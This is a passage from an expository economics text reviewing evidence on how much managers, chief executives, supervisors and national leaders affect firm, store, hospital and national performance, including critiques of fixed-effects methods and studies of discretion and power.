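Other managers sometimes mattered more than the chief executive. Knowing who the chief executive was did not help explain a firm's debt, and most of the improvement in explaining acquisitions came from knowing who the division heads and chief operating officers were.

The differences between managers looked large. The average firm made 0.77 acquisitions a year. Compared with what was normal for the firm, a manager at the 25th percentile made 0.54 fewer and one at the 75th made 0.41 more. Debt was 5 percentage points below normal at the 25th percentile and 9 points above at the 75th. Return on assets, which Bertrand and Schoar measured before interest, tax and depreciation, was 3 points below normal and 3 points above, against an average of 16%.

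But these gaps are between estimates that each include some luck, so the carry-over figures are a better guide to what a firm gets when it hires someone with a good record. If a manager's first firm earned 3 points more than expected, the second earned about 0.9 points more (3 × 0.31). That would be worth $9 million a year to a company with $1 billion in assets. Dividends and cash holdings carried over much more strongly than profit did, which suggests that managers repeat their financial habits more reliably than their success.

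Managers who made many acquisitions spent less on equipment and research, and those who borrowed more kept less cash. Acquisitive managers and those who held a lot of cash tended to have lower ROA effects. Managers with higher ROA effects earned more and were more common at firms with large shareholders, who have the most reason to watch what managers do. Bertrand and Schoar took this as a sign that some styles are better than others. But they said they had not estimated managers' causal effect, because executives are not assigned to firms at random.

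### Why the usual significance test fails

Bertrand and Schoar relied heavily on the F-test, which compares how much variation a set of labels explains with how much the same number of meaningless labels would explain. If the labels are meaningless and each year's unexplained variation is independent of the previous year's, F should be close to 1. With 200 managers, an F above about 1.2 is statistically significant.

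The remainders are not independent. A firm that borrows to build a factory has high debt for years, and some of those years will fall within one manager's tenure. Suppose each mover spends five of the ten recorded years at each of two firms, at the beginning or the end, and managers have no effect on anything. The average F then depends on how much of one year's deviation carries over to the next:

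| Carried over each year | Average F with no manager effects |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 |
| 17% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 70% | 3.5 |

Bertrand and Schoar's F-statistic for chief executives was about 2.0 for both return on assets and acquisitions, and 2.5 for cash holdings. Luck that persists from year to year could produce figures like these on its own. They allowed for correlation between a firm's years, but their correction works only when each estimate draws on many firms, and each manager's estimate usually draws on two.

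Their largest values of F, 16.7 for capital investment and 33.6 for overheads, are too high for this explanation. Yet these two policies have the weakest carry-over in the first table, so a very high F is not evidence that managers carry a style from firm to firm. Both policies also varied widely between firms. Overheads averaged 26% of sales with a standard deviation of 98 points, so a few extreme cases may have driven the result.

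### Managers placed at random firms

*A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model* (Carow, 2024) describes how Fee and colleagues tested the method. They took chief executives who had changed firms and reassigned them to firms chosen at random, and the manager effects remained significant. The effects were also significant when they replaced the firms' real policies with simulated numbers in which each year depended on the last. In their own large panel of American firms, they failed to confirm that a manager's effect at one employer matched the effect at the next. They concluded that styles do not transfer and that standard F-tests are unsuitable for detecting them.

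In *Revisiting managerial "style"*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) tried to replicate the original study with the same data sources. Their manager effects were generally smaller and less significant than Bertrand and Schoar's. They then kept each manager's spells but randomly assigned them to firms where the manager had never worked. Managers can't have influenced those firms, so the effects should have vanished, but the random data gave results about as strong as the real data. Carow adds that, across 14 outcomes and three types of executive, significant effects were more frequent in the random data, which also produced similar correlations between a manager's first and second firms. This last result is the most damaging because those correlations had been the best evidence for portable styles.

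Carow nevertheless thinks the random placement test can be too strict, and simulated 10,000 datasets in which individuals did affect results. After random reassignment, their effects were still significant on the F-test in 8,774 of them. A significant result in shuffled data therefore doesn't prove that the effects estimated from the original data are spurious. The problem was worst where few people changed firms, because reshuffling people who never moved doesn't change the links between firms.

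A better check is whether shuffling reduces the share of variation that individuals explain. The share fell in 9,064 of Carow's 10,000 simulated datasets, compared with about half of those in which individuals had no effect. Carow recommends comparing the fall in the real data with the fall in simulated data that has the same structure and real individual effects. Carow's figures do not settle the dispute over *Managing with Style*, because the simulated firms and boards differ from the American data. But if managers had strong and consistent styles, Jarosiewicz and Ross should probably have seen a clear fall when they shuffled the managers, and they did not.

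### Managers and risk

Schoar has continued to defend and extend the method. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) applied it to beta, which measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market. A share with a beta of 1.2 tends to rise or fall by 1.2% when the market moves by 1%. Their sample was much larger than the original and covered 1,683 managers who moved among 1,675 firms between 1992 and 2016.

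Adding managers to the model raised the share of variation in beta that it explained from about 43% to 50%. A manager at the 25th percentile lowered beta by 0.20, and one at the 75th percentile raised it by 0.16. About 43% of the individual effects were statistically significant, when only 5% should be by chance. The same objection applies to that comparison, since a big project or a large debt can change a firm's beta for years, whoever is in charge.

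The evidence on managers' backgrounds is harder to dismiss. Managers who started their careers in a recession had beta effects 0.24 lower than those of other managers. Luck at the firms they later ran can't have determined whether they started in a recession, although cautious firms may prefer to hire such people. Age and gender showed no link to beta effects.

Bertrand and Schoar had also tested whether a chief executive's business degree and year of birth predict how a firm is run. They compared chief executives of the same firm, including those promoted from within, so they did not need anyone to change employers. They also had to test only a few coefficients instead of a separate effect for each of hundreds of managers. Firms led by chief executives with MBAs paid lower dividends, and their investment depended more on market value and less on available cash. Their return on assets was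 more than 1 percentage point higher. Firms whose chief executives were born ten years later had debt ratios about 2.5 percentage points higher. These results support the idea that people with different backgrounds run firms differently, but they don't show that the degree or the generation is the cause, because a firm may choose a different kind of executive when its needs change.

### Styles that boards hire

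The regression gives the same λ whether a manager imposes a style on a firm or the board hires the manager for that style. A board might decide to expand by buying competitors and then look for a chief executive who has done it before. Acquisitions would rise when the new chief executive arrived, just as they would if that person had persuaded a reluctant board to make them.

Bertrand and Schoar tested whether the firms had begun to change before the managers arrived. They repeated the analysis as if each manager had joined the second firm three years before the real date, and looked for signs of the manager's style in those years. The carry-over for debt fell from 0.40 to 0.02, and for dividends from 0.80 to 0.06, so the managers had not merely arrived in the middle of a change. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge that a board could still have settled on the new policy and waited for the right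 person to carry it out.

Two further findings count against the view that boards simply match managers to the firm's needs. Managers of a given style did not cluster in particular kinds of industry, such as fast-growing ones. The manager effects also did not grow when the regression left out the firm's changing conditions, although they should have if they merely reflected those conditions. But a board may be responding to plans and problems that don't appear in the accounts.

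Departures that the board did not plan are a stronger test. If managers impose their styles, policies should change after a death or retirement too, but Fee and colleagues found unusually large changes only when the board had brought about the departure. Those changes were larger when the firm probably had more candidates to choose from, which Fee and colleagues think suggests that managers' styles do affect policy and that boards choose managers with those effects in mind.

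By contrast, Jenter and colleagues found large policy changes after executives died, so successors whom a board had not planned to appoint may sometimes bring their own policies. Boards may also treat a death as an opportunity to change direction.

How replaceable a manager is depends partly on whether the board hired them for their style or they imposed it themselves. Suppose a board wants to cut costs and has six candidates who would do so in much the same way. The decision to cut costs could transform the firm, but it would matter little which of the six the board hired. The choice of manager matters much more, for better or worse, when the manager imposes a policy that no likely successor would have adopted.

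### How scarce attention could magnify small differences

In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos (2021) offer a theory of how small differences in expertise could grow into large differences in what firms do. This would help explain how managers could differ greatly in style even when boards choose from people with similar training and experience.

In their model, a manager has limited attention to divide between two areas, such as marketing and operations. Conditions in each area change unpredictably. The manager studies them, picks a strategy for each area and explains it to the staff, who have to carry it out. The profit from one area is

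θ² − (a − θ)² − β × average of (a − e)²

where θ is the change in conditions, a is the manager's strategy, e is what an employee does and β is the importance of coordination. If θ is 10 and both the manager and the staff respond fully, the area earns 100. If nobody responds, it earns zero. If β is 2 and the manager changes strategy while the staff carry on as before, it loses 100. A strategy that nobody else understands can therefore be worse than no change.

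When coordination matters enough, the manager does best to explain only one new strategy, in whichever area seems to have changed more, and to leave the other area close to its standard routine. Expertise affects this choice because a manager with poor information about an area should estimate its change cautiously. Suppose conditions have changed by 10 in both areas, and a manager's information is 60% reliable for marketing and 50% reliable for operations. On average, the manager will estimate a change of 6 in marketing and 5 in operations, and so will tend to choose a marketing strategy.

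A manager who expects to choose marketing has little reason to study operations, since most of what they learn will go unused. As they shift their attention to marketing, their information about operations gets worse, and they become even more likely to see the big opportunities in marketing. In a complex environment, the best policy is to give marketing all of their attention. A colleague with slightly better knowledge of operations would focus on operations instead, and the two would run very different firms.

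Managers do better to focus on the area they know best only when attention is scarce and conditions are hard to understand. In a simpler business, a marketing expert does better to spend more time on operations, where they know less, and the difference between marketing and operations experts shrinks. Dessein and Santos expect strong styles in start-ups and technology companies, and more generalists in mature industries. More capable managers should also have weaker styles, because they can follow both areas well enough.

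The theory makes it harder to tell whether a board chose a manager's style or the manager imposed it. In complex environments, a board with no preference between marketing and operations should still hire a specialist in one of them, so pronounced styles can be common even when boards choose well. The theory also separates style from skill. If the two areas are equally promising, a marketing expert and an equally capable operations expert should earn the same profit on average, even though staff, suppliers and customers would notice a great difference between them.

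Dessein and Santos's model shows that such effects are possible, but not how common they are. It also suggests one reason why researchers have had trouble finding styles that managers carry from firm to firm. A marketing expert who leaves a young software company for a mature food producer should stop concentrating on marketing and start compensating for what they don't know. A regression that gives this manager a single fixed effect for both jobs would show little carrying over, even if the manager had set the software company's whole direction.

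## What managers do that changes results

A manager fixed effect measures how much a manager influenced results, but not how. A shop's sales could rise because a new manager chose better products, got more work out of the staff, put the right people on the tills or set up a better system for reordering stock. A manager who is good at one of these may not be good at the others.

| Channel | What the manager does | Evidence that would point to it |
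|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Chooses what the organisation will do | The effect is smaller where head office makes the choices |
| Motivating and teaching | Gets more out of each worker | The same person, working alone, produces more under one boss than under another |
| Coordinating | Fits people and tasks together | The team produces more although nobody works faster |
| Installing routines | Sets up practices that other people follow | The gain outlasts the manager, and other sites can copy it |

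The four channels are easier to separate among lower-level managers than among chief executives. One company may have hundreds of managers doing nearly identical jobs, whereas chief executives use all four channels at once and no two chief executives have quite the same job.

### Supervisors and their teams

In *The Value of Bosses* (2012), Lazear, Shaw and Stanton studied a large service company whose computers timed every customer transaction. The data covered 23,878 workers and 1,940 supervisors between 2006 and 2010. Workers changed supervisor three or four times a year, so the researchers could compare the same worker's speed under different supervisors.

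The average team had nine workers, each handling about ten transactions an hour. Replacing a supervisor at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised the team's output by about 12 transactions an hour, slightly more than adding a worker would have. That is about 1.3 transactions per worker, compared with a gap of about 3.4 between workers at the 10th and 90th percentiles. A worker's output therefore depended more on the worker's own ability than on the supervisor, whose total effect was large because it reached all nine workers.

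Supervisors had a smaller effect on each worker in larger teams, because some of their help goes to one worker at a time. Other help reaches the whole team at once, and Lazear and colleagues estimate that doubling a team's size would raise the supervisor's total effect by about 60%.

These supervisors did little hiring or assigning of tasks, and their staff worked separately, so most of their effect probably came from motivating and teaching. A worker who moves to another boss should keep what the old one taught but lose the old one's encouragement. Six months after a move, 35% of the effect of having had a good supervisor rather than a bad one remained, and after a year 26% remained. This suggests that supervisors differed more in how well they motivated people than in how well they taught. They may still have taught a great deal, because teaching that all of them did equally well would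 not show up as a difference.

Lazear and colleagues rated supervisors on the output of their experienced workers, then tested whether the ratings predicted the output of new recruits. Recruits joined whichever team had a vacancy, so their assignment to supervisors was close to random. The ratings did predict recruits' output, with an effect 72–80% as large as perfect ratings would have shown.

The paper also estimates that a team with an average supervisor, which completes about 100 transactions an hour, would complete 18 fewer without one. This estimate is much weaker than the other results because every team had a supervisor, and it depends on the assumption that a supervisor at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th.

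An escape-room experiment gives more direct evidence of what happens when nobody is in charge. *Managers and the Management of Organizations* (Roberts and Shaw, 2022), a review of research on middle managers, reports that 63% of teams finished within the hour when the experimenters first asked them to choose a leader, compared with 44% of other teams. The teams chose their own leaders, so the gain probably came from having a leader and not from the leader's unusual talent. However, solving puzzles for an hour is very different from running a company, so the effect may not be the same for executives.

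### Keeping people

Managers can also affect who stays. At the service company, workers were 12% less likely to leave in a given period if their supervisor was one standard deviation better than average at raising output.

In *People Management Skills, Employee Attrition, and Manager Rewards* (2018), Hoffman and Tadelis studied retention at a large American technology firm, using data on more than 1,000 managers and 10,000 employees. The firm asked employees six questions about their manager, such as whether the manager made expectations clear, coached them and was someone they could trust. A manager's score was the average share of employees who agreed.

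The scores were noisy. A manager who scored 10 points above another one year scored only 3.7 points higher the next, on average. Hoffman and Tadelis therefore used each manager's score in one survey to predict the score in the other, and related departures to the predicted scores. With this correction, 1.98% of employees left each month under a manager at the 10th percentile and 0.77% under one at the 90th, a difference of about 60%. Without it, the difference would be about 25%.

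An unpleasant project might lead employees both to rate their manager poorly and to leave. Hoffman and Tadelis tested for this by looking at new recruits, who had not contributed to their manager's rating, and at managers who moved between sites or job functions. The estimated effects were about as large as before, although the estimate for recruits was too imprecise to be conclusive. The effect was larger, in percentage terms, for departures the firm regretted than for other departures.

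However, employees of well-rated managers did not get faster pay rises, more promotions or more patents, and their performance ratings were not reliably higher. Good people managers at this firm seem to have kept staff without making them measurably more productive, though an engineer's productivity is hard to measure. Even so, if replacing someone costs four months' salary, having a manager rated at the 90th percentile rather than the 10th saves a nine-person team almost half of one person's salary a year.

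Some of this ability may just depend on where managers direct their attention. Roberts and Shaw describe an experiment at a German bakery chain that asked randomly chosen existing store managers to do what they could to reduce employee departures. The managers spent a little more time talking to employees and a little less on sales and costs, and departures fell by 25%.

### Running a store

*Managers and Productivity in Retail* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2023) tracks managers who moved between stores at two large retailers, one American and one British. Head office set prices, products, branding and personnel policies, so differences between managers couldn't come from those decisions. Store managers still hired, scheduled and motivated staff, and kept the shelves full.

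Within groups of stores that shared managers, replacing a manager at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th raised sales per worker by 22% to 82%. On average, the gain was equivalent to adding a fifth employee to a team of four. Better managers also used less energy for the same sales, which suggests their skill extended beyond handling staff.

The share of variance that managers explained is much less certain. Metcalfe and colleagues put it at 25–35% overall, but their estimates for eight groups of stores range from 5% to 149%. A share can exceed 100% when good managers tend to work in bad stores, because the two effects then partly cancel out in the stores' results. Some groups were also small. Even the four largest at the American retailer had 13 to 18 managers each.

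To check their estimates of manager effects, Metcalfe and colleagues used the first 30 months of the British retailer's data to predict sales per worker in the next eight months. The effects were 85% as large in the later period as in the earlier one. At the American retailer, the effects estimated before the Covid-19 pandemic were about half as large during it. These results support the estimates, but most managers never changed stores, so lasting local conditions, such as a new housing estate nearby, could also be part of why the predictions worked.

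Managers seem to matter less in some other workplaces. Metcalfe and colleagues cite estimates that managers explain 9% of the variation in productivity among Italian social security offices and about 7% among car plants. They also cite a study of hospitals that found managers had no measurable effect on health-related outcomes. They suggest that managers who deal with customers have more scope to change results.

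### Putting people in the right jobs

A manager can raise output by changing who does what, even if nobody becomes more skilled or works harder. Roberts and Shaw describe an Indian garment maker where air pollution slowed some workers more than others. Attentive line managers moved the most sensitive workers to less exposed lines. A manager one standard deviation more attentive than average could avoid most of the loss, saving the firm about $43,000. In the Italian offices, better managers raised productivity largely by persuading less productive staff to retire.

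Companies can also gain by assigning managers to the right teams, but Lazear and colleagues found that the gain was small. Good supervisors helped fast workers slightly more than slow ones, so putting the best supervisors with the best workers would have raised output by less than 1% compared with doing the opposite.

Metcalfe and colleagues estimate larger gains in retail, where the best managers tended to run the worst stores. Moving those managers to the best stores would have raised sales by 2.2% at the American retailer and 6.1% at the British one. But they also show that this pattern could be partly an illusion. Suppose a company moves managers only when their stores perform poorly overall. A weak manager can then stay in a strong store, and a strong manager in a weak one, as long as the combined performance is acceptable. Better managers will tend to be found in worse stores, both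 among the pairs that stay together and among those that split up, even if the company first matched them at random. Researchers can estimate manager effects only where somebody has moved, so their estimates would exaggerate the pattern.

Neither retailer seems to have been good at recognising its better managers. Incoming managers were no better on average than those they replaced, and neither pay nor experience was clearly related to a manager's effect. The service company did not give better supervisors larger teams either, although its worst supervisors were more than twice as likely as the rest to leave.

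### How chief executives spend their time

*CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (Bandiera, Prat and colleagues, 2020) recorded what 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms did during one working week. The firms were in Brazil, France, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Researchers telephoned the executives or their assistants every day and noted how long each activity lasted, who took part and whether it was planned.

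An algorithm then found two patterns of activities that tended to occur in the same diaries, without using data on the firms' performance. Executives whom the paper calls "managers" visited plants, dealt with production staff and suppliers, and met people one at a time. "Leaders" spent more time with other senior executives and in meetings that brought several departments together. Most executives did some of both, so each got a score between 0 (pure manager) and 1 (pure leader).

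Among firms with the same staff and capital, sales were 7% higher where the chief executive was one standard deviation closer to the leader type. This could be because successful firms need, or can afford, executives who hold such meetings. Bandiera and colleagues therefore examined 200 firms with accounts from before and after the chief executive's appointment. Before the appointment, firms that went on to hire leaders had not been improving faster than the others. Afterwards, their productivity rose relative to the others', but the difference was clear only from the third year.

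Better motivation should affect sales quickly, whereas a new strategy, a better senior team or new routines may take years. The delay is therefore more consistent with executives making decisions, coordinating across departments or installing routines than with their motivating staff. But the diaries don't show what anyone decided in the meetings, and an executive who copied a leader's calendar might not get a leader's results.

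The average advantage of leaders also doesn't mean that every firm should have one. Suppose six firms need a leader and four need a manager, and a firm earns 10 with the right type and 7 with the wrong one. Only four of the firms that need a leader find one, so the other two have managers, as do the four firms that need them. The firms with leaders average 10 and the firms with managers average 9, even though managers do just as well as leaders in the right firm.

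Bandiera and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their data and estimated that 17% of firms had the wrong type of chief executive. The share was 5% in the richer countries and 36% in Brazil and India. In the model, mismatches happen because boards can't fully tell candidates apart, and candidates of the more common type apply for jobs that don't suit them. These estimates depend on the model, which allows for only two types of firm and two types of executive.

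A follow-up study, *CEO-Firm Matches and Productivity in 42 Countries* (Dahlstrand, László and colleagues, 2025), replaced the diaries with four survey questions and covered about 4,800 manufacturers. The researchers inferred which type of CEO each firm needed from the type that similar firms in rich countries had. Compared with firms that needed a leader and had one, firms that needed a leader but had a manager were 20% less productive, and firms that needed a manager but had a leader were 15% less productive. Dahlstrand and colleagues calculate that correcting all the mismatches would be associated with a 9% rise in productivity.

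That figure probably overstates the effect of better matching. Well-matched firms were more likely to have foreign owners, have a supervisory board and trade internationally, any of which could raise productivity directly. The 15% gap is also between two different kinds of firm, so some of it may have nothing to do with the chief executive.

### Practices that outlast the manager

The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen developed a way to score how well a firm is managed, whoever is in charge. Interviewers ask plant managers how they run operations and handle staff, then rate the answers. In a large sample cited by Bandiera and colleagues, firms that scored one standard deviation higher had about 16% higher sales with the same number of staff.

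Bandiera and colleagues had both this management score and the chief executive's diary for 156 firms. A one standard deviation increase in the management score was associated with about 21% higher sales, and the same increase in their measure of the executive's behaviour with about 17%, each with the other held constant. The executive's behaviour doesn't seem to be just a sign of good routines elsewhere in the firm. But the sample is small, and both figures are correlations.

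Experiments provide better evidence that practices cause the gains. Bloom and colleagues ran a randomised trial of management practices in Indian cotton-weaving firms. Roberts and Shaw consider it perhaps the most striking demonstration that practices improve performance. Some managers had known about the practices but believed, often wrongly, that they didn't suit their firms. Whether a firm adopts a practice that anyone could copy may therefore depend on somebody's judgement.

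The United States government created another test during the Second World War, when it offered training to managers and supervisors at firms involved in war production. It could train only about half of the 11,575 firms that applied, and chose which ones at random. Ten years later, according to Roberts and Shaw, the trained firms had 16% higher sales and 27% higher productivity than the other applicants. The gains could have lasted because the firms kept the new routines or kept the people who had learned them.

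Which of these explanations is right affects what a company loses when a good manager leaves. Suppose one store manager prevents empty shelves by walking the aisles every morning and spotting what will run out, while another sets up a reordering rule that works equally well. Sales are the same as long as both managers stay. When they leave, the first store loses its advantage unless the successor is as good at spotting what will run out, but the second store keeps the rule, and the company can introduce it in every store. The first manager can also bargain for higher pay by threatening to leave, while the second has little leverage once the rule is running.

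Practices such as performance pay can replace part of a supervisor's work. At a bank that Roberts and Shaw describe, managers in risk management closely oversaw an average of 3.5 people each, while those in wealth management, where pay depended on performance, had eight. But the most productive lines in American steel mills combined careful hiring, performance pay and teamwork, and a firm that copied only one of these might gain little, so someone has to choose practices that fit together.

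Comparisons between managers are likely to undervalue those who introduce good routines. If a manager raises a store's sales by 10% through a rule that the successor keeps, sales are equally high under both. A regression with manager fixed effects will show no difference between the two and may attribute the whole gain to the store.

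## How limits on power change a leader's effect

A store manager can't ruin or rescue a store through its prices if head office sets them. Chief executives also differ in their discretion, meaning how much choice owners, law, rivals, staff and custom leave them. Researchers expect the same person to have more effect, good or bad, where fewer people can block their decisions.

A simple model makes the claim precise:

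result = usual level + θ × q + luck

Here q is how much better or worse a leader's choices are than a typical leader's, and θ (theta) is how strongly that difference affects results. More discretion means a larger θ. Suppose q has a standard deviation of 1 among chief executives. If θ is 4 percentage points of return on assets (ROA), differences between them produce a variance of 16 in ROA. If colleagues and owners block half of what each one wants, θ falls to 2 and the variance to 4. The average result stays the same because q averages zero.

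The variance would also fall from 16 to 4 if θ stayed at 4 but chief executives differed half as much from one another. A small measured effect therefore doesn't by itself show that leaders face tight limits.

In 1987 Hambrick and Finkelstein traced a manager's discretion to three sources: the firm's internal organisation, its environment and the manager's own character. They added that a manager with many options may still leave things as they are. Staff also limit discretion by objecting or delaying work, and this limit could weaken if AI agents replaced them.

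### Powerful chief executives and variable results

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out why sharing a decision makes results less extreme. Suppose a firm considers 100 projects, 50 that would each earn $10 million and 50 that would each lose $10 million. Every executive approves 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones, and makes mistakes independently of the other executives.

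| Who decides | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Total profit | Standard deviation per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | 40 | 10 | $300 million | $6.4 million |
| Two executives who must agree | 32 | 2 | $300 million | $5.0 million |

The second executive stops eight bad projects and eight good ones, so average profit is the same but profit varies less. With a different mix of projects, adding the second executive would change the average too. If only 20 of the 100 projects were good, the chief executive alone would break even and the pair would make $96 million. If 80 were good, the chief executive alone would make $600 million and the pair would make $504 million.

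Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005), in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, tested this idea on 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. They treated a chief executive as more powerful if he or she:

- had founded the company (9% of firm-years);
- was the only one of its senior executives on the board (29%);
- was chairman and also president, or chairman of a firm that had no president or chief operating officer (41%).

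In a typical month, a company's share return differed by 6.5 percentage points from what the market's movement predicted. This gap was about 18% larger under a founder and 5% larger where the chief executive was the only insider on the board. It was not clearly different where the chief executive held several titles. Each of the three kinds of power was associated with a 26–40% larger standard deviation of return on assets over the eight years. These figures account for the firm's size, age, debt and industry, and the chief executive's shareholding.

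Powerful chief executives did not do worse on average. Founders' firms had a higher return on assets than others, firms with a single insider on the board had a lower one, and chief executives' titles were unrelated to it. When Adams and colleagues added these three measures of power together, the fifth of firms with the most powerful chief executives included both the best and the worst performers.

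However, the sample consists of companies that were in the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies in 1998, so it would miss a company that a powerful chief executive had ruined by 1997. The true spread is therefore probably wider than estimated, and the true average under powerful chief executives may be lower.

All three kinds of power made share returns more variable in industries where experts thought managers had a lot of discretion, but none did in industries where they thought managers had little. This is good evidence for the theory, because power over colleagues should matter little if regulation or the nature of the product leaves few choices to make. Any tendency to rate volatile industries as high in discretion would not explain why power mattered only in high-discretion industries.

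Adams and colleagues found that unusually good or bad share returns became more likely in the two years after a chief executive became the only insider on the board, which is one measure of power. Extreme returns did not make such a change more likely, as they might if boards rewarded success with more authority or turned to a strong leader in a crisis.

The estimate for founders was redone with two instruments: whether the founder had died before 1992, and how many founders the firm had. The estimated effect on the volatility of share returns became four times as large, nearly enough to double the volatility of an average firm. An effect that large is hard to believe, and it suggests that the instruments also reflect other differences between founders' firms and older companies. Founders may also be bolder than other chief executives, and so produce more varied results even with the same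 power.

Power over directors seemed to matter less than power over colleagues. Results did not vary more where the chief executive helped choose the directors, perhaps because outside directors rely on the chief executive for information and seldom take part in daily decisions.

### Countries and forms of ownership

Limits on executives also differ between countries. Crossland and Hambrick (2007), in *How national systems differ in their constraints on corporate executives*, compared American, German and Japanese firms and found that the CEO effect was far larger in the United States than in Japan. They attributed this to American culture allowing individuals more freedom to act and tolerating more uncertainty and risk.

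Their follow-up, *Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (2011), covered 15 countries and found that chief executives had more effect on performance where they had more discretion. The United States ranked first for discretion and Sweden sixth. Discretion tended to be lower in countries with collectivist norms, concentrated ownership and inflexible employment.

These comparisons fit the claim that constraints reduce a leader's effect, but customs that restrain executives also influence who becomes one. If Japanese boards choose chief executives who think alike, the CEO effect will be small even if nobody ever overrules them. Estimates for single countries can also rest on few firms. The 2011 study's estimate for Sweden, a CEO effect of 9.9%, came from 25 very large companies.

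Quigley and colleagues got 16.6% from 178 listed Swedish companies between 1997 and 2013. Their main interest was in comparing these with 1,501 private companies that also had more than 250 employees, where the CEO effect was 23.8%. The gap grew when they compared 174 pairs of firms with similar size, profitability and industry:

| Share of variance in ROA | Private firms | Listed firms |
|---|---|---|
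| Year and industry | 5.5% | 3.3% |
| Firm | 22.5% | 46.9% |
| Chief executive | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| Unexplained | 44.5% | 33.4% |

In percentage points of ROA, the standard deviation associated with chief executives was about 6.7 in private firms and 4.8 in listed ones.

Private firms have fewer outsiders to satisfy than listed firms, which face more regulation, closer board oversight, and analysts who expect them to meet quarterly targets. But private firms often have one dominant owner who can veto the chief executive's decisions, and in the comparison between countries, executives had less discretion where ownership was more concentrated. An owner who is also the chief executive does not face that veto, but a hired manager may have less freedom under a single owner than under thousands of scattered shareholders. Quigley and colleagues did not separate firms run by their owners from those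 run by hired managers.

Private firms also had tighter finances. Their debt was 3.2 times their equity, compared with 1.2 times at listed firms, and they had less cash and other short-term assets to cover their bills. They took less risk on average, too. If these limits reduced what chief executives could do, something else must have more than offset the reduction.

Chief executives may have a larger measured effect in private firms than in public ones because they have more freedom from outsiders, but Quigley and colleagues accept that private chief executives might instead vary more in ability. The Danish family successions make the difference in ability plausible. Lasting luck could also explain part of the gap if it is more common in private firms, since multilevel models like Quigley's do little to filter it out.

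### Public hospitals

The heads of public hospitals have less control over prices, pay and customers than most company executives do. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero (2025) report that Janke, Propper and Sadun found little evidence that chief executives affected performance in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The obvious explanation is that chief executives there have too little control to affect performance.

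Evidence from Chile makes that explanation less convincing. Superiors there used to appoint public hospital chief executives at their own discretion, and 99% of them were doctors in 2004. A reform then introduced open competition for the job and raised its pay by about 25%. Muñoz and Otero studied 182 hospitals, 88 of which adopted the new system at different times between 2005 and 2019. The staggered timing let the researchers compare each of the 88 with hospitals that had not yet adopted it. Over the three years after adoption, deaths in hospital fell by about 8% from an average of 2.6% of patients, or roughly two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

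The fall in deaths doesn't seem to be due to hospitals treating healthier patients. Patients in the public system can't choose their hospital, hospitals can't turn them away, and deaths did not rise at neighbouring hospitals or at home. The share of chief executives with management training rose by more than 35 percentage points, and fewer doctors left.

Muñoz and Otero also rated chief executives by following those who had run more than one hospital. A chief executive one standard deviation better than average lowered the death rate by about a fifth. The reform raised the quality of appointees by a quarter of a standard deviation, which would account for about a 5.5% fall in deaths. Results did not improve in the few hospitals that reappointed the same person under the new system, so the reform is more likely to have worked by improving selection than by paying executives more to work harder.

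In the model's terms, the reform changed q, the quality of the people, and left their formal powers largely unchanged. Results improved, so θ can't have been near zero, even in a job with many restrictions. British reforms had given hospitals more autonomy, accountability and financial incentives, but had not put more emphasis on selection. The NHS result might therefore mean that its chief executives were too similar for differences to show, or that autonomy on paper gave them little practical control. It doesn't rule out that a better chief executive could have improved an NHS hospital.

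### National leaders who died in office

Limits on power vary much more among national leaders than among company executives. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office to test whether leaders affect economic growth. Their data included 105 leaders who had died in office since 1945. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because a failing economy might provoke an assassination. Of the natural and accidental deaths, 57 had enough data on growth before and after.

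For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. The average change was close to zero. Rises and falls can cancel out, as they did in share prices after chief executives' deaths, so the test is whether changes in either direction were unusually large.

The calculation works as follows:

1. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points a year, or a variance of 36. If years are independent, a five-year average has a variance of 36 ÷ 5 = 7.2.
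2. The difference between two such averages has a variance of 14.4, even if leaders make no difference.
3. Around the deaths, the variance was 31% higher than expected, an excess of about 4.5.
4. If the dead leader and the successor were unrelated in quality, each contributed half of this, or 2.25. The square root is 1.5.

A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore added about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true figure is higher.

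Jones and Olken also ranked the change in growth around each leader's death against changes at other times in the same country. The changes around deaths were unusually extreme. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 2% of the time on the ranking test and 6% on the variance test. When they treated each leader as having died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual. Growth rates also did not predict when leaders died.

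Leaders affected growth mainly in autocracies. The variance of growth changes was 62% higher than expected around the deaths of 29 autocrats, which implies an effect of 2.1 percentage points a year, but no higher than expected around the deaths of 22 democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was clear for nine who ruled without political parties and undetectable for 15 who ruled with them. Inflation also changed unusually after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders did.

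Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised land and founded a one-party state. After Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the rebels, and the economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year.

The difference in leaders' effects between autocracies and democracies is less certain than the separate results for each suggest. Under simple assumptions, if leaders mattered equally in both, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear by chance about one time in eight. Easterly and Pennings also found no such difference.

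Leaders' effects in democracies could also be hard to detect because successors resemble the leaders they replace. When a prime minister dies, a colleague from the same party often takes over. If the correlation between the two leaders' quality is 0.9, θ would have to be about three times as large to produce the same change in growth as it would with two unrelated leaders. Democratic leaders might therefore have considerable influence even if growth shows no detectable change after they die in office.

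Leaders also need officials who can carry out their orders, even when nobody can block those orders. Jones and Olken found no clear effect of leaders in the poorest third of countries, including among 11 autocrats there. They suggest that weak state institutions may limit what a leader can do.

### From states to firms

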